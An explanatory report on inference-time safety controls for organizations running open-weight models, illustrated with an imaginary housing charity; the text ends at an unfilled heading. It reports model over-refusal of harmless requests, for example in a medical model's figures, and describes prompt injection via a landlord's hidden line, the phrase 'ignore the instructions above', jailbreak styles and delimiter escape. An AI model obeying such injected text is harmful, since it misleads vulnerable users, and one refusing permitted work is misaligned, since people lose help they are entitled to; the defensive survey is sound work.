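# Safety Controls for Organizations That Run Open-Weight Models Without Training Them

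## What can an organization control when it runs a model it cannot train?

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that the developer adjusted during training and that determine how the model responds to text. Most of the capable open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

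An open-weight model comes with less than an open-source one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most open-weight releases leave out the training pipeline and datasets, so a recipient can run and alter the finished model but cannot rebuild it. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none supplied the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

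A closed model, by contrast, stays under its developer's control, and customers usually reach it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The developer can therefore protect the model in several ways, including the training interventions, content classifiers and enforcement of usage policies that Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) name in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Downloaded weights retain only the effects of training, chiefly trained-in refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests. The developer may also publish a content filter, but whoever runs the model has to install it. The host of a closed model can correct a flaw for every customer at once, whereas a corrected open-weight model helps only those who adopt it, as Tse and colleagues observe.

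A deployer is an organization that runs a model for its staff or the public. A deployer with engineers, data and computing power can continue training the model where the developer stopped. Many small organizations have none of these and are left with inference-time controls, which are safeguards that act while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged. There are four main kinds. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions. A guard model, a separate classifier, checks whether a request or an answer breaks a policy. Activation steering changes the model's internal numbers during a run to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Decoding constraints limit which pieces of text the model can output next or change their probabilities.

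### Why small organizations run open models

In a Mozilla survey, 30% of developers who chose open models gave lower cost as the main reason and 28% cited privacy (Shrivastava, 2026, *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*). Running a model locally also suits places without a reliable internet connection and cases where sensitive data must stay on the premises. But the organization then takes on the infrastructure, security, software updates and legal compliance that a vendor would otherwise handle.

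In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%, but trail closed models* reports that 79% used open models, but only 51% of those users had a model in production. The production rate was 53% at businesses with 2 to 50 staff and 57% at the largest enterprises. Large firms have more budget and expertise, so SlashData infers from this small difference that neither is the main obstacle. All respondents were already building with AI, so the 79% doesn't measure how many organizations in general use open models.

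Traffic figures also need care, because a fairly small group of heavy users can account for much of the volume. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that passed through the hosting company Vercel's AI gateway in August 2026. In June, when the share was already 29%, only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran such a model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

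The example from here on is an imaginary housing-advice charity with 30 staff and one server fitted with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most language models run. Tenants write to its assistant through the charity's website, and caseworkers use the same assistant to summarise letters and tenancy agreements. Together they send about 2,000 messages a day. The messages mention debts, illnesses and violent partners, so the charity does not want them on another company's machines. Keeping them on its own server limits the charity to less capable models. Mozilla found that, on one widely used index, the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on a single GPU scores twenty-three points below.

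### The path of one request

Suppose a tenant types, "My landlord has changed the locks. How do I get back in?" The charity's website software places the system prompt in front of this message. The prompt might include instructions to keep to housing matters, avoid predicting how a court case will end, and give the emergency number if someone is in danger. If the tenant has uploaded a letter from the landlord, the software adds its text as well. The system prompt affects the model only as part of this combined text.

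A guard model can examine each request before it reaches the main model. Llama Guard, a well-known example, is a language model fine-tuned to sort prompts and responses by type of hazard. If the guard model finds a violation, the software can return a fixed reply without running the main model.

The request then goes to the serving engine, the software that loads the weights and answers requests. The engine's tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A prompt of T tokens then becomes a table with T rows, in the notation of *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026). Each row is an embedding, a list of d numbers that represents one token. The charity's instructions, the tenant's question and the landlord's letter are now all rows of the same table. Markers show where each part begins, but the model gives the charity's rows priority only as far as it was trained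 to.

The table passes through the model's layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from the rows and adds the result to a running sum called the residual stream. The numbers at each layer are the model's activations, and activation steering changes them. In the simplest form of activation steering, the engine replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where v is a list of numbers representing a direction such as "decline this" and α sets how strongly it is applied. One way to obtain v is to run the model on texts with and without a certain instruction and take the difference between the two sets of activations.

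After the last layer, the model produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The engine converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. A decoding constraint changes the scores before the engine picks a token. To forbid a token, the engine sets its score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The charity could use this to sort incoming messages by restricting the model's output to one of five labels, such as "eviction" or "repairs".

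A guard model can check a complete answer before the tenant sees it. But many services stream answers as the model generates them. The guard then has to check the text in chunks, and a reader may see the start of an answer before the guard rejects the rest.

### Which safeguards each way of running a model permits

The four safeguards need different degrees of access. System prompts and guard models need only text, so they work even with a model behind someone else's API. Decoding constraints need the scores the model gives each possible next token. Steering needs the model's internal activations, which are harder to access than an organization with the weights might expect.

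vLLM, the engine that appears most often in the software projects surveyed by *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (2026), saves money by handling many people's requests in a single pass. Its table holds rows from many conversations, and their arrangement changes at every step, so a safeguard meant for one tenant's request has to find that tenant's rows each time. Khatri (2026) explains in *Undercurrent* that the extension points of such engines give access to the final scores but not the activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) supplies a plug-in that lets a deployer read and alter the activations, with the layers, vector and strength set in a configuration file. Such add-ons can be fragile. Khatri's library, which only reads activations, depends on undocumented parts of vLLM and accepts only one minor version of it, so a routine engine upgrade can disable the safeguard.

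Smaller deployers often use llama.cpp, an engine designed for modest hardware. Steering is more readily available there, and the Debian manual page lists an option for adding a "control vector", another name for a steering vector. llama.cpp's *GBNF Guide* describes how to restrict output with a formal grammar or a JSON schema, which is a template for structured data.

A rented endpoint is an open-weight model that a hosting company runs and to which it sells access by the token. The customer works through an API, and as Tse and colleagues note of research on model internals, an API alone does not provide the access that such work requires. Steering is therefore out of the question unless the host offers it. The tenants' messages also leave the building. (A charity that rents a bare machine and installs its own engine is, for the purpose of control, running its own server.)

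A desktop application puts the engine and the model on one person's computer. One example is llamafile, which is built on llama.cpp. Its documentation page *CLI arguments* warns that options may differ between the bundled engine and the newest version. If the charity used desktop applications, it would have up to 30 separate copies of every setting, and each user could change their own.

| Safeguard | Own server | Rented endpoint | Desktop application |
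|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the user can often edit it |
| Guard model | Yes | Yes, called separately before and after the model | Only if the application can pass text through one |
| Activation steering | Yes, with llama.cpp or a vLLM plug-in | Only if the host offers it | Only if the bundled engine exposes the option |
| Decoding constraints | Yes | Only the kinds the host offers | Only if the bundled engine exposes the option |

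### The people a safeguard may face

The most common case is a mistaken user. For example, a tenant asks in good faith whether she may stop paying rent until the boiler works, and a confident wrong answer could lead to her losing the flat. She is not trying to bypass the safeguards, so instructions and checks may work well for her even if a determined person would defeat them.

A hostile user wants an answer that the charity does not want to give, such as a convincing forged reference from a previous landlord. When the model refuses, he may try a jailbreak, a message written to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. Saglam and Kalogerias write that jailbreaks usually rely on role-play, hypothetical stories or obfuscated instructions. They consider the weakness fundamental because a model learns to refuse from a finite set of examples, while the range of possible messages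 has no practical limit. The charity can still do a good deal to stop him because his messages pass through its server, where it can apply all four safeguards. It can also slow down or block his account.

A poisoned document may come from someone who never contacts the charity. A landlord could add a line in white type to an eviction letter, telling any AI that reads it to advise the tenant to leave at once. This is prompt injection, and the tenant who uploads the letter is its victim. The charity cannot control the landlord, but it decides which documents the model receives and what the model can do after reading them. It may also be able to detect the attack. Attention Tracker, a method demonstrated by Ko and colleagues, measures how strongly selected parts of the model attend to the original instruction while it processes the prompt. A low value suggests that other text has drawn the attention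 away. The method needs the model's internal states, so in practice the charity has to control the engine that runs the model.

Caseworkers and administrators pose different risks. A caseworker can paste the wrong client's file into a conversation or approve whatever the assistant proposes. Mozilla reports that users approve requests from AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions) by default up to 93% of the time, so requiring human approval is a weak check. An administrator can delete the system prompt or switch off the guard model. Inference-time controls don't restrain the person who configures them, so the charity depends on ordinary measures such as separate passwords, a log of changes and a second person's approval.

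The charity cannot affect a stranger who has downloaded the same weights and runs them elsewhere. Its safeguards don't apply to his copy, and Casper and colleagues describe filters that come with a model as "trivial for users with access to the model to disable". The developer cannot recall copies already made, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. The charity does not add to the danger the stranger poses as long as it only runs a model that was already public and passes no altered version on.

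### Two measures of a safeguard

Evaluations of safeguards mostly report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which an attacker obtains a harmful answer:

attack success rate = harmful goals achieved ÷ harmful goals attempted

The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines or a safeguard blocks:

false refusal rate = harmless requests refused or blocked ÷ harmless requests sent

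The attack success rate and the false refusal rate each mean little alone. A server that refused every message would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

Both depend on the test prompts. The collections that Saglam and Kalogerias used include WildJailbreak and HarmBench. WildJailbreak's evaluation set has 2,000 harmful requests in deceptive framing and 210 harmless ones in equally odd framing. HarmBench contributed 400 harmful requests in plain words. The same model can do well on plain requests and badly on disguised ones, so anyone reporting an attack success rate should name the test set and state how many attempts the attacker had for each goal.

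Someone or something must also decide which answers count as harmful. Saglam and Kalogerias used an automatic moderation service from OpenAI, which scores a text in 13 categories of harm, and took the highest score. They reported that these scores did not rise on the harmless prompts. The scores alone cannot reveal false refusals, because "I can't help with that" is as harmless as a useful answer, so an evaluator who wants to measure false refusals has to check whether the person got help.

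The two rates also apply to very different numbers of people. Suppose that ten of the charity's 2,000 daily messages are attacks, each with its own goal, and that a new guard model cuts the attack success rate from 40% to 10% but raises the false refusal rate by one percentage point. The charity would prevent three harmful answers a day and turn away about twenty more people with harmless questions. Some of them would be tenants asking how to get past a lock, a question that would suggest burglary in most other settings. Whether the new guard model is worth using depends on what the three answers would have contained and on whether those twenty people can reach a caseworker instead.

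## How much protection does a system prompt give?

A system prompt can influence a model's answers but can't guarantee that the model will follow it. The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one text, so a user's line "ignore the instructions above" competes with a charity's instruction to "keep to housing matters". The serving engine doesn't check the answer against the system prompt, so if the user's line has more influence, the charity's instruction fails without any error or warning.

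Developers reduce this risk by training the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking that settles which instruction wins when two conflict. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the order as system prompt, user's message, earlier conversation and, last, the output of tools such as a web search. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the rule as a filter on possible answers. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the answers that satisfy the source ranked i-th. Working down the ranking:

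Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model should therefore follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranking one. If the charity forbids predictions about court cases, the model should still reply in Polish when a tenant asks, because it can do that without making a prediction. It should not give a tenant the odds of winning, even if the tenant demands them.

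Training makes a model's behaviour resemble this filter, but no model runs the filter as a program. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI wrote tasks in which a high-ranking message set a simple rule that a short program could check, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote low-ranking messages designed to get the rule broken, and revised them when they failed. The researchers then trained GPT-5-Mini, a small closed model, by rewarding answers that kept the rule. Its average score on 16 tests of conflicting instructions rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When the system prompt contained a safety policy, the training cut unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. The value of a written policy therefore depends heavily on how the developer trained the model.

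A deployer without training capacity gets this benefit only by choosing a model whose developer has trained it to rank instructions by role. Even these models learn fewer than five levels, because developers fix the role labels during training, according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026). The charity's caseworkers and tenants both write as users, so the trained ranking doesn't separate them. The system prompt can state that caseworkers rank higher, but the model may not follow that instruction. Models can also fail to apply the levels they have learned. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that internally give the user's request more weight than the system prompt.

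### Policies, reminders and delimiters

The most common design is a stated policy. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote 21 such policies for *OffTopicEval* to turn general models into single-purpose assistants. Each policy set out the assistant's role, what it should handle and what it must refuse. It also included rules for resisting prompt injection, a fallback reply for anything out of scope, and examples of good answers and refusals. For the charity, the fallback might be "I can only help with housing. To speak to a caseworker, call this number."

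A reminder repeats the important instruction after the user's message, so that it is among the last things the model reads before answering. The charity's software adds it automatically. Guo and colleagues tested this repetition, often called a sandwich defence, on GPT-5-Mini before and after they retrained it. It made the original model more robust but slightly reduced its capability. For the retrained model, add-on measures like this brought small gains in robustness with a larger loss of capability, and some made it less robust.

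Delimiters mark where outside text begins and ends. The charity could put a landlord's letter between two unusual character strings and use the system prompt to tell the model to read the text between them but not follow any instructions in it. An attacker who knows the strings can write the closing one into his letter, so the software should generate new strings for each request. Even then, delimiters don't guarantee protection, because they are text that the model has to interpret.

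*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* observes that the same words can be an instruction or data, depending on the context. Marking the text cannot remove this difficulty. In a landlord's letter, "Reply by Friday to confirm that you are leaving" is information the tenant needs, but it becomes an injected instruction if an assistant that can send email acts on it. Reminders and delimiters also give much less protection against an attacker who keeps changing the wording.

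### Refusing more often or telling requests apart

A new system prompt can make a model refuse more harmful requests either by making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or by making it refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these two effects with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements.

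The method starts from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false alarm rate FA is its false refusal rate. Each rate is then converted with z, which gives the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. Thus z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Two measures follow:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

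The first, d′, measures discriminability. It is zero when a model refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often, and it grows as the two rates move apart. The second, c, is the response criterion, and a lower value means the model refuses more readily.

In an invented example, a model refuses 88% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones under one prompt, so d′ = 1.175 + 1.282 = 2.46 and c = 0.05. Under a stricter prompt it refuses 94% and 18%, so d′ = 1.555 + 0.915 = 2.47 and c = −0.32. The model tells harmful requests from harmless ones about equally well under both prompts, although anyone who looked only at the harmful requests would see an improvement. If these rates held for the charity's 2,000 daily messages, ten of them attacks, the stricter prompt would stop an average of less than one more attack a day and refuse about 159 more harmless messages.

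Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests and changed only the system prompt. Ten of the models have open weights and three are closed (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench and XSTest, harmless requests that sound dangerous from XSTest, and conflicting instructions from IHEval.

The 72 system prompts were divided into eight families, each with a different priority. Each family had prompts at three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. Vague prompts named only the priority, as in "Be safety-first when responding." Explicit prompts added the conditions under which the priority applied, and the clearest prompts also included instructions for doubtful cases. A judge model sorted about 2.4 million responses into six types. For six of the families, one of these types matched the behavior the prompts were meant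 to produce.

| Prompt family | Priority | Matching response under other families | Under this family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Answer safe requests directly | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Refuse | Decline requests that may enable harm | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| Clarify | Ask when the intent is unclear | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Safe Help | Offer limited help or a safe alternative | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Hierarchy | Follow higher-ranking instructions | 1.3% | 9.1% |
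| Source Isolation | Treat quoted or retrieved text as data | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Evidence | Answer only what the information supports | No matching type | No matching type |
| Transform | Classify or summarise text without obeying it | No matching type | No matching type |

Every prompt family made the response it asked for more common, but none guaranteed it. The figures for Hierarchy and Source Isolation are low partly because the judge saw only the response and used these labels only when the response explicitly mentioned ranked instructions or untrusted text. A model that ignored an injected command without saying so would not have been counted.

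The researchers report partial eta squared for their analysis of refusals. This is the share of variation that one factor explains, after setting aside the variation explained by the other factors in the analysis.

| Factor | Effect on discriminability (d′) | Effect on willingness to refuse (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | .914 | .942 |
| Prompt family | .080 | .286 |
| Clarity of the prompt | .014 (not significant) | .188 |

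All 13 models refused more readily under Refuse prompts than under Answer prompts, with average c falling from .553 to .302. For a model with a d′ of 2.37, about the average in the study, these values imply that it would refuse roughly 74% of harmful and 4% of harmless requests under an Answer prompt, and 81% and 7% under a Refuse prompt. Clearer prompts had a similar effect. Average c fell from .506 for vague prompts to .363 for those with a fallback rule, while d′ hardly changed (2.36 versus 2.41).

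The closed models answered only 28 to 30 of the requests in this analysis, while the open-weight models answered 850. This difference doesn't explain the result, because the contrast was sharper among the ten open-weight models alone (.063 against .360 for prompt family). A more serious limitation is that the analysis counts every response other than a refusal as a failure to refuse. If a prompt leads the model to ask a would-be burglar why he wants to open a lock, that counts as a miss, even though the model has given him no information. This may be one reason Clarify prompts had a lower average d′ (2.28) than Answer prompts (2.46). The labels are also imperfect. One human rater agreed with the automated judge on 68.6% of 105 responses, though agreement was higher on those the rater called refusals (18 of 21).

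Changing only the system prompt also raised or lowered refusals substantially in preliminary experiments for *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), and prompts that stressed safety made models decline more harmless requests. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) tested several defences on harmless requests and found that the effect of a safety reminder varied widely across models and question sets.

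A deployer who wants better discrimination should therefore consider the choice of model first. Among the open-weight models that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested, d′ ranged from 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 3.02 for Gemma-4-31B. Larger models weren't always better. Gemma-4-12B, which ran on a single GPU, reached 2.82, compared with 2.29 for Llama-3.3-70B. The charity could gain more by switching to a model like Gemma-4-12B than by repeatedly rewriting its prompt.

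### Prompts for models that can act

An agent that looks up a case file or sends a letter can do damage before anyone reads its answer. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to prevent mistakes in 580 office tasks, such as handling email, calendars and customer orders. In 182 of them, the tools returned errors, incomplete data, hidden instructions or other problems. An agent passed only if it made the right tool calls and gave a correct final answer.

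The first remedy, adding safety instructions to the system prompt, barely changed the scores of three strong models from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.3 points, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 0.4 and GPT-5.2 Pro lost 0.3. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the weakest of the six models tested, gained 5.5 points. It often chose the wrong tool, and the instructions gave explicit guidance on tool use.

The other remedy was execution-time guardrails, which examined each proposed tool call before the software carried it out. They checked whether the agent had supplied valid details, skipped a necessary tool or proposed a pointless call. If a check failed, the agent received an explanation and could try again. After two failed retries, the software blocked the call and alerted a person. All six models improved by 2.8 to 7.7 points, and each gained more than it had from the prompt. With the guardrails, Claude Opus 4.5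 succeeded at 30 of the 151 tasks it had previously failed and failed 2 of the 429 it had previously completed.

These scores mostly measure how well a model uses tools, not whether it refuses harmful requests. The guardrails also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a capable closed model that had helped write the tasks and judged the results. A charity running the same checks on its own smaller model might gain less. The advantage of the design is that the software, not the model, makes the final decision on whether an action goes ahead.

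*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested prompts against harmful requests on four small open-weight models. Each of the 296 requests came with a link to a web page that would help with the harmful goal, and the researchers counted how often the model fetched the page. They tried a standard safety warning in the system prompt, a line in the tool's description forbidding harmful use, and both together.

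| Added text | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 48.6% | 88.9% | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Safety warning | 82.4% | 43.9% | 75.0% | 47.0% | 62.1% |
| Restricted tool description | 56.1% | 41.2% | 82.4% | 59.5% | 59.8% |
| Both | 70.9% | 35.8% | 69.6% | 47.0% | 55.8% |

The warning made Qwen-2.5-3B fetch more harmful pages and the other three models fetch fewer. A model that fetches a harmful page can still refuse to answer after reading it. But the result shows that a sensible-looking instruction can backfire on a particular model, and the deployer couldn't have predicted this from the wording. The short line in the tool description lowered the rate of harmful fetches for all four models, though the best combination still let through more than a third of the requests.

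The user's language also matters. In the main experiment, which kept the system prompt in English, ten models fetched the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% of the same requests in six other languages. Translating the system prompt and tool description into the user's language raised the rate in four closed models by a further 5.8 to 12.1 points, depending on the language. If the charity's tenants write in Hindi or Swahili, a prompt that works in English may protect the charity less than its staff expect.

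In a third experiment, models controlled a robot in a simulated hospital room. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models on 270 harmful commands, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, and 270 harmless counterparts. It then applied Self-Reminder to the 17 models that had violated medical ethics in more than 80% of the harmful cases. This technique tells the model, both in the system prompt and after the user's command, to be "a responsible AI" and avoid harmful or misleading content.

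The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. Fifteen of the 17 models improved, but the best result was still a violation rate of 71.9%. Refusals of harmless commands showed no consistent change across the models, but the medical model medgemma-4b-it went from refusing 7.0% of them without the reminder to 96.3% with it, which made it useless as an attendant.

Nakao and Takemoto's explanation is that a reminder relies on what the model has already learned about harm, so it does little for a model with weak safety training. Their test doesn't show how much a reminder would help a safer model, since they tried it only on the worst. It does show that a deployer can't make up for a poor choice of model with a short reminder. Among the open-weight models in the full comparison, the larger and newer ones violated the rules less often.

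### Scope, tone and referral to a person

System prompts are better suited to describing a model's job than to stopping someone determined to misuse the model. Lei and colleagues tested whether 21 single-purpose assistants would stay within their jobs by giving them exam questions on unrelated subjects. The written policy was enough for a suitable model such as Qwen-3 235B, which refused 99.3% of the off-topic questions and accepted 99.0% of the questions within its remit. Mistral 24B refused 99.9% of the off-topic questions but also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate ones.

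Smaller models varied widely. Qwen-3 8B refused 99.0% of the off-topic questions, while Llama-3.1 8B, which is the same size, refused 25.5%. Both can run on modest hardware, so a charity that compared only their memory requirements would miss this difference.

The models refused far fewer off-topic questions when the researchers disguised them as relevant ones. Qwen-3 235B refused only 28.7%, and Llama-3.1 8B refused 1.6%. A short reminder that pointed the model back to its policy improved refusals of off-topic questions, by as much as 41% for Llama-3.3 70B. For the charity, disguised questions are a minor concern if the worst outcome is free help with chemistry homework, but they matter more if the system prompt is also its only barrier to forged references.

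Tone is even easier to control. A tenant has no reason to fight an instruction to use short sentences, avoid legal jargon and stay calm with someone who is distressed, and an occasional lapse does little harm. The same is true of an instruction to ask clarifying questions. Gupta and Tanwisuth's Clarify prompts raised the share of responses with clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%, the largest absolute change that any prompt family produced in its intended behaviour. The charity could instruct the assistant to ask whether a tenant has a written agreement before it explains her rights.

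Instructions to refer tenants to a person also fit well in a system prompt, provided that they name the situations. "If the tenant has a court date within 14 days, give the caseworkers' number before anything else" leaves much less to the model's judgement than "Refer serious cases to staff", because the model doesn't have to decide which cases are serious. No prompt produces its intended response every time, so anything that every tenant must see should not depend on the model. The charity's website can print the emergency number and the caseworkers' number below each answer.

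## How well do safety classifiers work?

A guard model can work even when a user gets the main model to ignore its system prompt, because the charity's software acts on the guard's verdict and the request or the answer still has to get past the guard. Attackers can target the guard too, and one who keeps retrying is a harder test than any described here. On ordinary traffic, the main difficulty is that a guard misses some harmful messages and can flag a larger number of harmless ones.

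### Before, after or during the answer

An input guard can immediately block a plain request for a forged reference, but it can't assess the answer the model would have given. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The same wording could come from someone planning a holiday show or someone building a bomb.

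An output guard checks the answer, usually together with the request. Seeing the answer removes some of the doubt, because general advice on firework safety is harmless whoever receives it. An output guard can also catch a bad answer to an innocent question. If the charity streams its answers, the software can hold back each sentence until the guard has approved it, but the guard then has to check each sentence without the text that follows.

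Some guards, including Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, also detect refusals. The charity could use this to count how often its assistant turns people away.

Checking both requests and answers stops more harm than checking only one, but it also causes more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 3% of harmless exchanges, and they never flag the same one, together they wrongly flag 6%.

### Four ways to reach a verdict

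Generative guards write their verdict as text. Llama Guard, which writes "safe" or "unsafe", established this design in 2023, and most later guards follow it. According to *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026), Llama Guard's developers started from Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters (weights), and used six categories of harm.

Shieldstral, a small guard from the French company Mistral AI, takes a shortcut. The deployer asks a yes-or-no question about a text, and the software reads the scores that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next token. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, turn these two scores into one number between 0 and 1:

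s = exp(z_yes) ÷ [exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)]

If the score for "yes" is two points higher than the score for "no", s is about 0.88. The software flags the text when s is above a threshold, normally 0.5.

An encoder guard converts a whole text into numbers in one pass, and a small final stage turns those numbers into a score for each label, without generating any text. Stepanov and Smechov's Opir models take the text and the list of labels together, so a deployer can supply new labels without retraining. The smallest versions have fewer than 100 million parameters and only separate safe text from unsafe. The family's training labels include instructions hidden in documents and emails. They also include harmless categories such as general medical information, which should reduce false alarms on innocent text about dangerous subjects.

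Reasoning guards apply a policy that the deployer writes. A conventional classifier learns a policy only from thousands of examples that people have sorted according to it, so changing the policy requires new examples and more training, which the charity can't do. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a written policy and a text, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. The charity could write, "Tenants may describe violence against them. Flag only messages in which the writer threatens someone or asks for help to harm someone." If this worked badly, the charity could change the wording the same day.

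OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than classifiers that write out their reasoning, and that writing out the reasoning takes time and computing power. A reviewer can read the reasoning, but it may not be what caused the verdict.

Decision models return scores for a fixed set of answers and write no text. One example is PolicyLM-1.7B, which reads a policy and scores several categories in one pass. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) present it in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, which they wrote for ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open-source safety tools. Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B* documents a smaller version, in which the software lists the policy's categories ahead of the message, with a marker before each category, and the model produces a probability at each marker.

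When a classifier answers several questions at once, its answer to one can influence its answer to another. Asking them separately avoids this but requires a run for each question. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) introduces a decision model that the company trained to keep its answers independent. Zentropi suggests asking uncertain questions again on their own before taking serious action.

A model that takes a policy as input may not follow every clause of it. Baseten warns that PolicyLM-1B bases its verdicts mostly on the content it is classifying, so editing one rule may not change the verdict. On Zentropi's benchmark of how well models follow a deployer's rules, CoPE-B-S1 scores 0.766 and an earlier model in the same family scores 0.634.

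### Open guards available in late 2026

| Guard | Parameters | What it judges against | Output | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B, 4B or 8B | Fixed categories | Written label | See download page |
| Shieldstral | 3B | The deployer's yes-or-no question | One score | Apache 2.0 |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 8B | Preset criteria or the deployer's own | Yes or no, with optional reasoning | Apache 2.0 |
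| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B or 120B | The deployer's written policy | Reasoning and a verdict | Apache 2.0 |
| PolicyLM | 1B or 1.7B | The deployer's categories (the 1B version also has a fixed list) | One score per category | See download page |

Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and redistribute a model, including commercially. Downloadable weights can come with stricter terms, so the charity should read the licence before building on a guard model.

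Shieldstral is the newest of the larger guards. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (August 2026) says it runs on a single GPU with 16 GB of memory and can judge images as well as text. The model catalogue LLM Reference dates version 4.1 of IBM's Granite Guardian to April 2026. Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* gives a single command that downloads the model and starts it on a local machine. Granite Guardian can also judge whether an answer is grounded, meaning that the documents supplied with the question support it.

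### What the accuracy scores measure

Most comparisons of guards report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A guard with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, although the plain average of the two is 55%.

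F1 doesn't count harmless messages that a classifier correctly lets through, so it depends on the mix of examples in the test. Before safety training, Calvi and colleagues' base model flagged nothing in one validation set, so it classified 37.8% of the examples correctly but had an F1 of 0. The other 62.2% must have been harmful, so a program that flagged everything would have had an F1 of about 77%. That is higher than the 61.1% their model achieved after training on public data alone. Their full training recipe raised its F1 to 88.7%.

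*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared guards on 7,794 answers from five public collections. The table gives each guard's average F1 across all five, weighted by the number of examples in each, and its F1 on two of them separately. The Qwen3Guard scores are for its strict setting, which treats borderline cases as unsafe.

| Guard | Weighted F1 | Recall | F1 on SafeRLHF | F1 on XSTest |
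|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 79.2% | 79.5% | 66.7% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.3% | 83.0% | 70.9% | 92.1% |
| WildGuard 7B | 77.9% | 72.3% | 64.1% | 94.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.0% | 79.9% | 70.0% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 64.4% | 52.5% | 43.7% | 89.0% |

The smallest Qwen3Guard scored within about two points of the version thirteen times its size. It also beat Llama Guard 4, which is twenty times its size and missed almost half of the harmful answers. The charity could therefore use a small guard model and keep most of its GPU memory for the main model.

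Liu and colleagues' own guard scored 81.6%, slightly above the best score in the table. But some of its training data came from the same collections as two of the five tests, which probably raised its score.

GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before its verdict, scored about the same as Qwen3Guard, which doesn't. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) say in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* that guards that reason do significantly better than those that only classify. But in Liu and colleagues' more controlled comparison, written reasoning changed the average F1 by between −0.2 and +0.7 points, depending on the size of the model. All the guards in that comparison started from versions that had already learned from written reasoning, so the comparison may understate the benefit. Even so, the charity has little reason to pay for written reasoning if standard categories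 of harm are enough.

### Why scores vary so much

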